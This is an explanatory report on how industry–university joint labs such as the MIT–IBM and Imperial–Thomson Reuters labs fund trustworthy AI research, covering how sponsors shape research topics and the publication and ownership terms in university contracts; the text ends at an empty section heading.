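# Industry–University Joint Labs as a Source of Funding for Trustworthy AI Research

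## What an industry–university joint lab is

An industry–university joint lab is a standing research unit that a company and a university run together under a multi-year agreement, with staff from both. The company, as sponsor, pays for the research or supplies computers, data or staff time instead. In 2017, for example, IBM committed $240 million over ten years to an artificial intelligence (AI) lab with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to MIT CSAIL's *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*, it was to be one of the largest long-term university–industry AI collaborations.

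Some joint labs study trustworthy AI, or whether AI systems are robust, safe, fair, private and explainable. The company that pays for this research often sells the kind of system the researchers examine, so it matters who picks the topics and who may publish the results. Both depend a good deal on the form of funding, and a joint lab is one of several forms.

### Joint labs and other ways of paying

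A joint lab differs from a simple grant because the company and the university share its management and staff. MIT and IBM announced the MIT–IBM Computing Research Lab, the successor to their 2017 lab, on 29 April 2026 (MIT, 2026). Each institution supplies a chair and a co-director, and each of the three research areas (AI, algorithms and quantum computing) has a leader from each institution. The original lab funded over 210 projects, which by MIT's count involved more than 150 MIT faculty members and more than 200 IBM researchers. In IBM Research's *Building the future of computing, together*, David Cox, the lab's IBM director, said that IBM doesn't just give universities money and hope for good results. IBM staff also sit on students' thesis committees.

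It is harder to tell how much of the work the two sides do together. MIT credits the projects with over 1,500 peer-reviewed articles, while IBM Research counts more than 550 joint MIT–IBM publications. If the two counts are comparable, a little over a third of the papers have authors from both institutions.

A company and a university set up a joint lab by signing an agreement. The company usually pays most of the cost, though the university may contribute space, faculty time or computing. In return, the company gets regular contact with the researchers, some say over what they study, and whatever rights to the results the contract grants. The agreements at MIT run for ten years. A five-year agreement between Imperial College London and Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to lawyers, set up a Frontier AI Research Lab. One of the lab's three leaders, Jonathan Richard Schwarz,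 is head of AI research at the company and a visiting professor at the university, according to Ntumba's *Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London announce new Frontier AI Lab*.

A gift requires only a short agreement between the donor and the university, and the donor acquires no contractual right to the results. The donor may pay once or year by year. UC Berkeley's *Partnering with industry to drive innovation and impact*, a guide for companies, accordingly lists philanthropy separately from research agreements. But a donor without rights can still have influence. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, provided $840,000 in one year for 12 doctoral students at the University of Pennsylvania's ASSET Center, which works on safe and explainable AI, after supporting ten students in each of the two previous years. Rajeev Alur, the centre's director, credited the two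 extra places to the interest of AWS's Automated Reasoning group, and both are for research at the intersection of logical reasoning and AI. The centre describes the money as "generously provided", which suggests a gift, but the donor's interests determined what the additional money was for. People may also dispute whether a company's money came with conditions, as they did over the AI ethics institute that Facebook funded in Munich.

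A sponsored research agreement is a contract between a company and a university for a defined piece of work. The principal investigator (PI), the researcher responsible for the project, carries out the work. The company pays for it and receives reports and the rights specified in the contract. The agreement ends with the project, typically within a few years.

The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab shows that a joint name does not guarantee joint research. Its *2024-2025 Call for Proposals* offered teams up to $60,000 for 12 months of work on human–AI collaboration. Teams had to promise a defined deliverable, report every quarter and send invoices, much as they would under a contract for a single project. IBM staff could not apply. Every team had to include at least one Notre Dame faculty member, but Notre Dame faculty could not lead. Winners kept ownership of everything they produced,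 provided they released it under an open licence, which is unusually generous for a contract of this kind. The lab therefore pays outside teams for projects in which the sponsor's researchers take no part, which differs considerably from the arrangement at MIT.

In a paid membership scheme, a company pays a university centre a fee, usually yearly, for access to people and events. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) offers corporate members executive seminars and meetings twice a year. Members can also send researchers as visiting scholars and work with faculty on projects that match the company's "biggest R&D challenges". An earlier Stanford HAI brochure for the scheme put the "annual wallet" that membership creates at $1,155,000, which can buy a good deal of research as well as access to events.

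Berkeley's Open Research Commons is harder to classify, but it is better described as a membership scheme with joint projects than as a joint lab. The programme belongs to Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, the university's AI lab, and began in 2019. Wave Computing (2019), a Silicon Valley AI company, announced that it was joining Amazon, Facebook, Google and Samsung on the advisory board. Facebook AI (2019) described continuing partnerships on campus between Berkeley's researchers and those of the companies. Staff from both sides therefore work together, as they would in a joint lab. But several companies take part at once, no single company runs the programme with the university, and new firms can join as members, as Clarifai (2024) did five years after the start.

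In a co-funded programme, a public funder and one or more companies pay jointly. The university signs with both, and the companies receive the rights that the programme's rules allow. The programme lasts as long as the public grant, often several years. It can overlap with a joint lab, since public money may help pay for the lab, as in the Dutch ROBUST programme.

The IBM–Illinois Discovery Accelerator Institute, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, also has some of this mixture. The Grainger College of Engineering's *Pioneering IBM, Illinois partnership extended through 2031* gives its founding investment as $200 million, only part of which was IBM's own research money. At the founding, the Chicago Quantum Exchange said that the total combined a ten-year research investment from IBM and the university with a large new building, which the State of Illinois supported.

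### What the research is about

The students whom AWS supports at Penn offer convenient examples, because the centre lists what each of them does.

Robustness is how well a system works when its inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail. A model may do well on data like its training data and badly on anything else. Behrad Moniri studies this problem in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and tries to predict how a model will perform in unfamiliar environments.

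Safety research aims to prevent a system from causing harm in use. Vivian Lin, for example, is developing a predictive safety monitor for autonomous vehicles, designed to give a warning before a vehicle gets into trouble.

Trustworthy AI covers more than robustness and safety. A system could have both and still give users no way to judge an individual answer. Helen Jin works on this problem, looking for explanations of AI output that practitioners such as surgeons or cosmologists can understand and act on.

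The label is loose, however. The same AWS money supports a project on clustering algorithms for massive datasets and another on reducing the resources that robots use when they make a series of decisions, neither of which is obviously about trust.

Whole labs also differ in how much they focus on trustworthy AI. The Imperial lab's founding purposes include safety and reliability. At its launch in May 2026, its director, Alessandra Russo, asked how researchers could build systems that are "reliably truthful" and how people could keep meaningful oversight of systems that act on their own. But *Imperial and Thomson Reuters mark launch of five-year Frontier AI partnership* (Langley, 2026) also reported that the partners were developing a large language model to compete with the world's best. The plans for MIT's new lab present reliability, transparency and trust mainly as requirements for business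 AI systems. A joint lab's total budget or paper count will therefore overstate its work on trustworthy AI, and outsiders can't easily tell by how much.

### Eight arrangements compared

The table covers four joint labs and four arrangements that fall outside the strict definition. A dash means that no public figure is available.

| Arrangement | Start | Announced sum | Duration | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
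| MIT–IBM Watson AI Lab | 2017 | $240 million | Ten years | Joint lab |
| MIT–IBM Computing Research Lab | April 2026 | – | Ten years | Joint lab |
| Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab | May 2026 | – | Five years | Joint lab |
| IBM–Illinois Discovery Accelerator Institute | 2021 | $200 million, including university and state money | Ten-year plan at founding; extended through 2031 | Joint lab, partly co-funded |
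| IBM and ETH Zurich | Renewed 2026 | – | Ten years | **Not a joint lab:** research partnership with funded professorships |
| Berkeley Open Research Commons | 2019 | – | Rolling membership | **Not a joint lab:** membership scheme |
| Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab awards | January 2025 (2024–25 round) | Up to $60,000 per team | One year | **Not a joint lab:** project awards to outside teams |
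| AWS support for Penn's ASSET Center | 2025 cohort, the third | $840,000 | One year | **Not a joint lab:** funding for doctoral students |

ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, has worked with IBM for seven decades, far longer than the other partners have had their labs. But whether a partnership counts as a joint lab depends on its structure, and IBM Research describes professorships and joint research at ETH Zurich without naming a shared unit or joint directors.

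IBM and MIT gave a funding figure for their lab in 2017 but none for its successor, so it is impossible to tell whether IBM's commitment has grown or shrunk. The old lab dealt only with AI, whereas roughly half of the new portfolio is to go to AI and half to quantum-related research, with much overlap. Even an unchanged budget could therefore mean less money for AI.

### How much business pays for

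Companies fund a small part of academic research. American universities spent $117.7 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2024, and businesses supplied $6.4 billion of this, or 5.4%, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The share was nearly the same in 2014, at 5.5%, although the amount has since risen by about 70%.

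Computer science relies slightly less on company funding than university research as a whole does. Businesses paid for $188 million, or 4.8%, of the $3.96 billion that universities spent on computer and information sciences. The federal government paid for about two-thirds, and the universities themselves for more than a fifth. In electrical engineering departments, where some AI research takes place, the business share was 4.2%.

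These figures cover every form of business funding and do not separate out joint labs. They also omit some company contributions, such as the salary IBM pays a scientist who works in a joint lab, because the survey counts only funds that universities spend.

Business pays for under 5% of academic computer science nationally, but its money can be heavily concentrated and so could matter a great deal to one department. Spread evenly over ten years, IBM's $240 million comes to $24 million a year, about an eighth of what business spent on academic computer science in 2024. The comparison is rough because IBM's money supported its own scientists as well as MIT's.

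### Why each side wants a joint lab

The partners state their motives mostly in their own announcements, where neither has much reason to dwell on what it gave up. Their stated reasons are still plausible.

For companies, the first attraction is expertise they lack. "We cannot do everything ourselves," said Hanhee Paik, who directs IBM's academic research programmes, and the company says it can keep its research ahead of immediate needs only by working closely with leading academics. Companies also want to recruit. The plans for the Imperial lab include "a direct pipeline for talent development", along with the chance to test research in demanding professional work. Companies seldom mention reputation, but it probably matters too. A firm that sells AI tools to lawyers has an obvious reason to want a well-regarded university's name beside its own on reliability research.

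Universities get money to support people for longer than a single project lasts. The first MIT–IBM lab funded more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers, and Imperial expects to host more than a dozen doctoral students on what Ntumba called "guaranteed multi-year funding". Academics also gain access to resources that few universities have. Thomson Reuters can open its own professional content to the Imperial researchers, and the partners plan to train large models together, which only a handful of companies had previously been able to do. MIT CSAIL also listed a commercial aim among the MIT–IBM lab's objectives, which was for faculty and students to found companies to sell what they invented there.

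The company's and the university's motives fit together most easily on doctoral students, whom the university needs to fund and the company may later want to hire. The fit is less certain on research topics. Quantum research now takes up about half of the joint lab's planned portfolio at MIT. This seems to reflect the priorities of IBM, which intends to deliver a fault-tolerant quantum computer (one that keeps working despite hardware errors) by 2029, but MIT had already started its own quantum initiative and may have wanted the change just as much.

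## How a joint lab chooses its research topics

Researchers at the MIT–IBM lab propose projects and the lab funds some of them, rather than assigning professors their topics. IBM's influence therefore depends on who can apply, who judges the proposals and how long the funding lasts. Other partnerships have different rules, and IBM has noticeably more say at Illinois than at MIT.

### A robustness proposal at MIT

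Suppose an MIT professor wants to measure how often language models give wrong answers when people misspell their questions or word them oddly. The professor hopes to test models from several companies, including IBM, and publish the failure rates.

The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Call for Proposals*, which opened on 4 May 2026, invited work on AI, algorithms, quantum computing or any combination of them, so a robustness study fits its themes. Finding a partner is harder, because every proposal must have one PI from MIT and one from IBM, and nobody from outside the two institutions can join the team. A professor who knows no one suitable at IBM can ask for help from Kenney Ng, the IBM scientist who manages the joint science programme and, according to MIT, also co-leads the lab's work on AI.

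IBM can stop the project here without a formal decision. If no IBM researcher wants to spend a year measuring the failures of IBM's models, the professor has nothing to submit, and the lab has no record of a rejected proposal. IBM can also redirect the project more easily now than later. The IBM partner might suggest leaving out competitors' models, or building a tool that corrects misspelled questions before the model reads them. Either change could improve the project, and the professor might welcome it, but the correction tool would turn an audit into product development. The professor can turn down an IBM researcher's idea in the same way, but that power is probably weaker because the professor may need the grant to pay a student, while IBM's scientists draw their salaries whether or not the lab funds them.

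The two PIs then write five pages describing one year of work, with milestones and deliverables. The lab expects a budget of $150,000 to $300,000, including MIT's full overheads, which supports a fairly small project. The example expenses in the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Project Proposal* (2025) form were two semesters' support for one graduate student, two weeks of summer support for the professor and a trip to a conference.

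In 2021, experts from both institutions reviewed each proposal to the lab (MIT, 2021). A steering committee of two members from MIT and two from IBM held an advisory discussion, the lab ranked the proposals, and the chairs made the final decisions. IBM therefore had three more chances to stop the professor's project: its reviewers could rate the project poorly, its committee members could oppose it, or its chair could refuse it.

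The chairs probably have the most influence over which projects are chosen. Each institution supplies one, and IBM's is now Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research. If the chairs must agree, either institution can veto a project, even one the reviewers ranked highly. MIT did not explain how the chairs settle disagreements or how often they depart from the reviewers' ranking.

The lab may have changed this procedure since 2021. The 2026 call sets decisions for 17 August and the start of work for 1 September, but does not name the people who decide. Winners must help review later proposals, so researchers whose work IBM has already approved have some say over new projects.

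In its first four years, the lab received more than 330 proposals and made 125 grants, a success rate of at most 38%. MIT did not break these figures down by topic, so it is unclear whether robustness proposals did better or worse than the rest.

If the professor wins, the award lasts for a year at most. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Project Proposal* form sets this limit, and so did the 2025 form, so it predates the new agreement. A doctorate takes several years, so the professor will have to win repeatedly or find other money. Each new application must list the papers, patents and presentations from earlier awards. IBM never has to cancel an awkward project, because it can decline to pay for another year. The lab expects to hold two calls a year, so a team that loses can try again fairly soon.

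The lab has supported longer projects. In Xconomy's *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs* (2018), David Cox, the lab's IBM director, described the first grants as exploratory one-year projects, some of which would grow into larger and longer ones. By 2021 several projects ran for more than a year, and the lab had just launched two large "signature" projects, which MIT called long-term bets. Neither was mainly about trustworthiness. One concerned linguistic structure in language models, and the other AI that learns cumulatively from experience.

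Companies other than IBM also had an interest in the topics. By 2021, seven had joined the lab as paying members, bringing in another $30 million, and each could have one to five research projects. Woodside, an energy company, wanted an autopilot for its natural gas plants, and Wells Fargo wanted to make better use of its financial data. A project that starts from a member's business problem leaves little room for an audit the member didn't ask for.

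### Berkeley and Illinois

At Berkeley's Open Research Commons, each Facebook project needed a graduate student, a professor and a Facebook researcher. Jitendra Malik, who was both a research director at Facebook AI and a founding director of Berkeley's AI lab, called these groups "triangles" and said no partnership could form without all three people. Each project therefore needed the Facebook researcher's consent, just as projects at MIT need the IBM researcher's. It also needed the student's consent, which may have offered some protection, since the student would do much of the work and have to build a thesis on it.

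It is less clear who thought of the projects. Facebook AI had its own scientific committee, chaired by its research scientist Piotr Dollár, identify them, and planned to start up to eight a year for five years. On this account, the sponsor looked for projects instead of waiting for applications. But another sponsor, Wave Computing, described the Commons as a place where students lead the design of projects, in an announcement that appeared in Fierce Sensors as *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*. Perhaps students designed the projects and Facebook's committee chose among them, or each company worked in its own way.

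An advantage of the Commons over a lab with a single sponsor is that a student whom Facebook turned down could approach another member. This helps only if the companies are interested in different topics. Facebook's list included robotics, computer vision, computational linguistics and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Microsoft Research, also a member, lists computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, planning, control and robotics. The lists overlap heavily, and neither includes robustness or safety, although Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, praised Microsoft's interest in "responsible, human-focused AI".

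Illinois and IBM settle much more before anyone applies. According to the IBM-Illinois Discovery Accelerator Institute's *Focus Areas for Fall 2024 RFP* (2024), they discussed their research goals at an annual meeting at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights in October 2024 and wrote a joint white paper. The November call for proposals ran to 16 pages, most of them detailed lists of problems. University researchers helped write these lists, but a professor who had not taken part in the discussions would have had to fit an idea to decisions others had already made.

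The professor with the misspelled questions would have struggled. Robustness had its own heading in the 2024 call, but under cloud computing, where it mostly meant keeping large computer systems running when parts of them fail. That section treated the robustness of AI as critical when AI runs important operations, so a study of AI systems that manage data centres would have fitted well, unlike a study of chatbots. Applicants in materials discovery, another of the institute's areas, faced a stricter condition because every method they proposed had to build on and improve Granite, IBM's family of AI models.

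Under the IBM-Illinois Discovery Accelerator Institute's *IIDAI RFP 2026*, at least two IBM experts review each proposal, together with the leaders of the research area from both institutions. The reviewers mainly assess technical merit, but "alignment with IBM priorities is a key factor in the final decision". Illinois encourages applicants to work with an IBM researcher but, unlike MIT, doesn't require it.

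Projects at Illinois can last two years, twice the limit at MIT. However, a team receives money for the second year only if it has made good progress and its plans still match IBM's priorities, so IBM can end a project halfway through. In the 2026 call, teams that already had conditional approval for another year had to compete again for new two-year awards. The institute described this as an opportunity to "realign" their work with its updated priorities. Any team without a new award would lose its funding in August 2026.

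### Quantum computing and the place of trust

The 2026 agreement made quantum computing one of the MIT–IBM lab's three areas, but the lab had already worked on it. Its first projects in 2018 included quantum computing for AI, and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2022-2023 Annual Report* (2023) listed quantum computing among the fields the lab was combining with AI. In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, Cox recalled that the early quantum work consisted of a few mostly theoretical projects, and said that everything had since become tangible.

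MIT may have wanted the change too, but a comparison with Illinois suggests that IBM's priorities were the main cause. On 30 April 2026, one day after MIT announced its new lab, the Grainger College of Engineering announced a five-year, $35 million renewal of the Illinois institute. The institute dropped materials discovery and climate research as separate areas and went from four areas to three: Platform for AI, Quantum-Centric Supercomputing and New Algorithms Discovery. MIT's three are AI, quantum and algorithms. Hanhee Paik of IBM co-leads the quantum work at MIT and is also IBM's contact for two of the three areas at Illinois. The two universities are unlikely to have arrived separately at almost the same list in the same week.

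The change matters for trustworthy AI because the old MIT–IBM lab explicitly included the subject in its research. One of its four founding themes was "A.I. for shared prosperity", which covered social uses of AI, and its first projects included tools for explaining what AI systems do. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2021-2022 Annual Report* (2022) listed a project on the causes of racial bias in American housing credit. A year later the lab named algorithmic fairness among the fields in its portfolio.

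Trust was still prominent in the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2025). The lab's directors mentioned fairness, reliability and trustworthiness, along with efficiency, in their opening sentence. Of the 11 projects the report profiled, two directly addressed whether people can rely on a model's output, and a third taught people when to rely on an AI assistant and when to ignore it. One student, Ching-Yun Ko, worked on proving how far an input can change before a neural network changes its answer, and found that one family of techniques for this treated some classes of input much less fairly than others. Another student, Jessy Han, studied racial disparities in criminal justice, including the effect of COMPAS, an algorithm that scores how likely people are to reoffend.

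Neither trust nor fairness has its own research area in the new lab. The joint announcement describes trust as a requirement for business systems but does not mention fairness or shared prosperity. The headings on the lab's home page, *AI, algorithms, and quantum for real-world impact*, do not mention them either.

Research on trustworthy AI has continued. Jacob Andreas, who now co-leads the AI area for MIT, has used the lab's support to study calibration, making a model's confidence match how often it is right. A calibration method that Maohao Shen developed as a student in the old lab has already gone into IBM's models. Cox wants to give language models some of the formal guarantees of ordinary software, and IBM already offers functions that check a model's answer for invented facts before a user sees it. Trustworthy AI therefore seems to have survived best where it makes IBM's products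 more dependable. Research on housing credit or criminal justice has no such obvious use for the company. A team can still propose it under the heading of AI, and the projects that began in September 2026 would be better evidence of its chances than any list of themes.

### Changing a field by choosing whom to fund

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, used a medical disaster and a mathematical model to show how a sponsor can change what a field believes without asking anyone to alter a result.

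In the late 1970s, heart specialists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether a drug made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick method. When one of them, Winkle, noticed possible deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's methods were the same before and after he took industry money. But the money helped researchers like him publish a great deal, and they later wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds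 of thousands.

In the model, money cannot influence the researchers unconsciously. Twenty simulated researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time, but they don't know these rates. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever treatment they think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and their colleagues'. They measure success in different ways, some of which may make the drug look better than it is and others worse.

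Now and then a researcher leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer learns a method from one of the existing researchers. A researcher who runs twice as many trials as another is twice as likely to be the teacher.

A company then enters the model. It looks for researchers whose methods put the drug's success rate above 48%, three points higher than the true rate, and pays for them to run extra trials. It has no other influence. If it pays for 100 extra trials a round, a researcher who ran 75 now runs 175 and becomes more than twice as likely to train the next newcomer. Methods that favour the drug therefore spread, along with the evidence they produce.

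Holman and Bruner found that even modest funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and that more funding reduced the likelihood further. The effect disappeared when everyone used the same method, because the company then had no reason to favor one researcher over another.

In the simulations, adding an independent public funder made the group less reliable if the funder counted company-paid trials when judging applicants, and considerably more reliable if it ignored them. Suppose the public funder supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. A researcher who can afford only 60 qualifies if the company pays for 20 more. The public funder then adds its support to the company's choice while believing that it rewards merit.

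The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* treated the model as a counterexample to the belief that industry money distorts science only by corrupting researchers. That treatment is about right, because the model shows that industry money can distort science without corrupting researchers, but not how often this happens.

The model also needs some adjustment to fit a joint lab. Holman and Bruner's company chooses between methods of answering the same question, which results in a false belief, whereas a lab that selects topics chooses between questions. Every paper the lab supports may be correct, and the harm, if any, is that too few people work on questions the sponsor would rather avoid. An AI company's interests are also more mixed than the drug makers' were, because it has good reason to want researchers to find faults in its products, though it might prefer that they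 report them privately.

### An invented example

Suppose a sponsor funds 100 university groups. Fifty audit AI products and publish the faults they find, and the other fifty build defences against such faults. Each year the sponsor renews funding for 60% of the groups doing audits and 80% of those building defences, and it takes on no new groups.

| Years elapsed | Auditing groups | Defence groups | Auditors' share |
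|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| 2 | 18 | 32 | 36% |
| 3 | 10.8 | 25.6 | 30% |
| 4 | 6.5 | 20.5 | 24% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 16.4 | 19% |

On average, the number of auditors per defence group falls by a quarter each year (0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75), so after five years about one auditor is left for every four defence groups. This happens without anyone suppressing a finding or asking a group to change its plans. The sponsor's staff might not notice what they had done, because they would have renewed most of the auditors in any one year.

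In practice a sponsor would fill the empty places. If new groups resembled the ones that survived, as newcomers do in Holman and Bruner's model, auditors would still make up 19% after five years. If the sponsor always gave half of the new places to auditors, their share would fall more slowly, to 36% after five years, and eventually settle at a third. Fair recruitment therefore reduces the effect of unequal renewal but doesn't remove it.

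Such a small preference has a large effect because renewals are frequent. If a sponsor instead made a single five-year award to each group, it would still have 50 auditors at the end. The one-year limit at MIT therefore deserves more attention than it gets, although nobody has published the renewal rates that would show whether the lab prefers one kind of project to another.

The example leaves out the quality of the auditors' research and their other sources of funding, either of which could make the outcome harmless. If their research was worse, the sponsor was right to drop more of them. They might also have found money elsewhere, since business pays for only a small part of academic computer science.

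### The case for letting sponsors choose

People who run the MIT–IBM lab and professors who work in it see IBM's influence on their topics as one of the lab's benefits. Cox argues that academics overlook problems because they share a frame of reference. IBM's researchers have a different one and can point out problems that their MIT colleagues "simply hadn't considered before". He added that the solutions are usually general and scientifically interesting, even when the problem came from a business.

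Several professors gave similar accounts to MIT in March 2026. Justin Solomon, who works on geometry, said that IBM's researchers translate messy engineering problems into mathematics that his group can tackle. One was how to combine AI models that different people had trained on different data for different tasks. Chuchu Fan, who studies robots and safety-critical systems, said that her early projects with the lab "largely shaped my own research agenda". Fan meant this as praise, and her examples support her, though a critic might use the remark against the lab. The collaboration led her group to combine language models with formal methods, which use logic to specify exactly what a system should do, and from there to work on verification. Auditors of AI systems could well find this work useful.

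Fan's account also describes how a sponsor can affect a field by changing what researchers want to study, in addition to choosing among them. Holman and Bruner's model leaves this out, since its established researchers never change their methods. The influence may be good or bad, depending on what the researchers go on to study.

The other part of the defence is IBM's ten-year commitment, which Cox said makes a big difference because it allows relationships to develop. He also said that the lab still makes "exploratory and contrarian bets". Andreas's group was able to pursue projects over several years. In MIT's *Creating AI that matters*, Anantha Chandrakasan, the university's provost and MIT's chair of the lab, credited the lab with advancing "foundational work" across many disciplines.

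This is persuasive about the lab as a whole but less so about any particular project. IBM has promised MIT ten years of support, but it commits to a professor for only one year at a time. That may hardly matter to a researcher whose interests stay close to IBM's, while one who wants to audit IBM's products has to ask permission every year. Cox said that the lab's early work was more speculative and that it is now clear which bets paid off. This knowledge probably influences which new projects the lab chooses. The lab also measures its success partly by whether companies use what it produces, and the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab* page reports that member companies put 54 of its innovations to work.

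The professors' testimony is also limited because all of them won funding. Their accounts are good evidence that a sponsor can widen a researcher's interests, but they don't show whom the sponsor left out. Nobody interviewed professors who failed to find an IBM partner or whose projects ended after a year.

### How to tell which account is right

The selection account and the lab leaders' account lead to different predictions about individual researchers. If a sponsor mainly selects among existing research, professors should work on much the same topics before and after they receive its money, as Morganroth did. The field would then change because some professors could afford more students than others. If a sponsor mainly introduces new problems, professors' topics should change after the award.

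An outsider could test part of this by comparing professors' papers from before and after their first MIT–IBM grant. But topics in AI change quickly for everyone, and a professor who moved to language models in 2023 would probably have done so without IBM's funding, so a proper test requires a comparison group. The best one would be the applicants who narrowly missed an award, since their proposals were presumably about as good as those that narrowly succeeded. The lab could commission this study at any time because it could identify those applicants from its rankings.

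Even a clear change of topic would not show whether the sponsor's influence was good for trustworthy AI, because professors might give up auditing to work on fascinating new problems. The most useful comparison would be between the success and renewal rates of proposals to test the sponsor's own products and those of proposals to improve them, where review scores are similar. Equal rates would largely remove the worry about selection among submitted proposals, while lower rates for audits would be hard to explain by poor quality.

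The figures would still miss the ideas that never became proposals because no IBM researcher would join them. To count these, the lab would have to record each request for a partner and its outcome, though Ng's emails may already provide a rough record.

The changes at Illinois offer another test of IBM's influence, and this one doesn't require confidential rankings. Materials discovery and climate research stopped being separate topics there in 2026, for reasons that probably had little to do with the quality of any one group's work. If the affected groups continue their work with other funding, IBM will have changed only its own portfolio. If they move into quantum computing or AI platforms, its decision will have affected far more than the projects it funds.

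## Who may publish and who owns the results

The contract for a project determines what the sponsor can do about the results. American universities usually let a sponsor read a paper before publication, have its own confidential information removed, and delay publication for a patent application, but they seldom let it forbid publication. Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues (2014), in *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, reported that most research universities in the United States and Canada had written policies along these lines, usually limiting any delay to less than six months.

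Joint labs rarely publish their contracts. The closest substitute is the standard terms universities offer for sponsored research agreements, though a joint lab may have negotiated better or worse terms for its researchers.

### What a sponsor may do to a manuscript

The University of Michigan's *Guide and Term Sheet for Negotiating with ORSP*, which tells companies what to expect from the university's research office, summarizes its approach as "Review, Not Approve". The sponsor gets at least 30 days to review a manuscript before the researchers submit it. If the sponsor finds its own confidential information there, the university removes it. If the sponsor finds a patentable invention, the university can hold the paper for another 60 to 90 days, because publishing before applying for a patent can forfeit patent rights in much of the world.

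Other institutions use the same steps with different time limits. Arizona State University's *RSP 406* (2004, revised March 2025) also allows 30 days for review but counts them towards a maximum of 90. Harvard's *Policy on Publications* (2011) gives a sponsor up to 30 days and, when necessary, 30 more. A model contract from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, gives the sponsor 45 days for review and up to 75 for a patent application, but the second period ends as soon as someone files the application.

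| Policy or model contract | Review | Extra time for a patent | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Up to 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Arizona State University | Up to 30 days | Up to 60 days | 90 days |
| University of Michigan | At least 30 days | 60–90 days | 120 days with a 30-day review |
| National Academies | At least 45 days | Up to 75 days | 120 days with a 45-day review |

These terms are negotiable. Harvard's provost can approve longer delays, and Arizona State has a waiver procedure for researchers who want to accept stricter terms. Michigan's 30 days is a minimum, so a sponsor that negotiated a 60-day review could hold a paper for 150 days.

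A contract can also protect publication in one clause and undo that protection in another. UT System's *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements* tells University of Texas negotiators to replace "approve" and "consent" with "review", then to check the rest of the contract for conflicting clauses. The confidentiality clause may cover everything the university develops during the project, as well as what the sponsor provides, or another clause may give the sponsor ownership of the data. Negotiators are to add a reference to the right to publish in either clause. Michigan avoids the confidentiality problem by refusing to treat any research results as confidential.

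In joint labs, the sponsor's employees are often co-authors, a difficulty that these policies barely address. The University-Industry Demonstration Partnership (UIDP), an organisation of universities and companies, publishes guidance on research contracts. According to its *Contract Accord 3*, a company may want to approve any paper that one of its employees helped to write, or to edit that employee's part. A university's policy doesn't release an IBM scientist from IBM's rules. A student can't simply drop the scientist from the paper either, because the same guidance calls for including everyone who has earned authorship. A sponsor could therefore block many of a joint lab's papers even if the contract gives it no veto.

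### The legal reason to refuse a veto

Universities object to publication vetoes on principle, and American universities also have a legal argument against them. US export controls can restrict who receives certain technology, including foreign nationals already in the country, which would cause problems for labs with doctoral students from abroad. The fundamental research exclusion exempts most university research from these controls, provided that the researchers remain free to publish.

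The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the exclusion in a section of its regulations titled *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The exclusion covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A company may review a manuscript solely to protect patent rights, if the review causes only a temporary delay, or solely to prevent accidental disclosure of its own proprietary information. A right to block a paper because it embarrasses the company serves neither purpose.

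If a university let a sponsor veto publication, it would have to find out whether export controls applied to the work. They might not restrict the project, since many technologies need no licence for most countries. But UMass Medical School warns its staff that they may face limits on the participation of foreign researchers, and Arizona State mentions substantial penalties. A negotiator can therefore tell a sponsor that the project might lose some of its students if the sponsor has a veto. Michigan presents the exclusion from export controls as a benefit to sponsors, because they also have fewer export rules to follow.

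BIS does not say how long a "temporary" delay may last. Iowa State University's *How to Identify Publication Restrictions* puts the limit at 120 days, and UMass Medical School puts it at 90. A paper that Michigan held for 120 days would just meet Iowa State's limit but exceed UMass's. These numbers seem to reflect each university's caution more than a precise legal limit.

The exclusion also covers only the results of the research. Controlled technology that a sponsor lends to the researchers remains controlled, so an unpublished AI model might be subject to the rules even though the paper about it is not. The separate rules for arms exports are stricter. The Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights* points out that these rules do not expressly permit even a review for patents or sponsors' secrets.

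Tax gives American universities another reason to resist. They are tax-exempt as charities, but Harvard and UIDP warn that restricted research may count as taxable business activity. Some institutions still accept vetoes. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, a study of clinical trials, cites a 2004 survey of 107 American medical schools in which about 85% would refuse to let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish, while the rest would allow it. In Britain, a sponsor that pays a project's full economic cost can control publication under one of the Lambert agreements, a set of model contracts. Japanese companies can censor academic papers from joint research, according to Kneller and colleagues.

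### A flaw in the sponsor's own model

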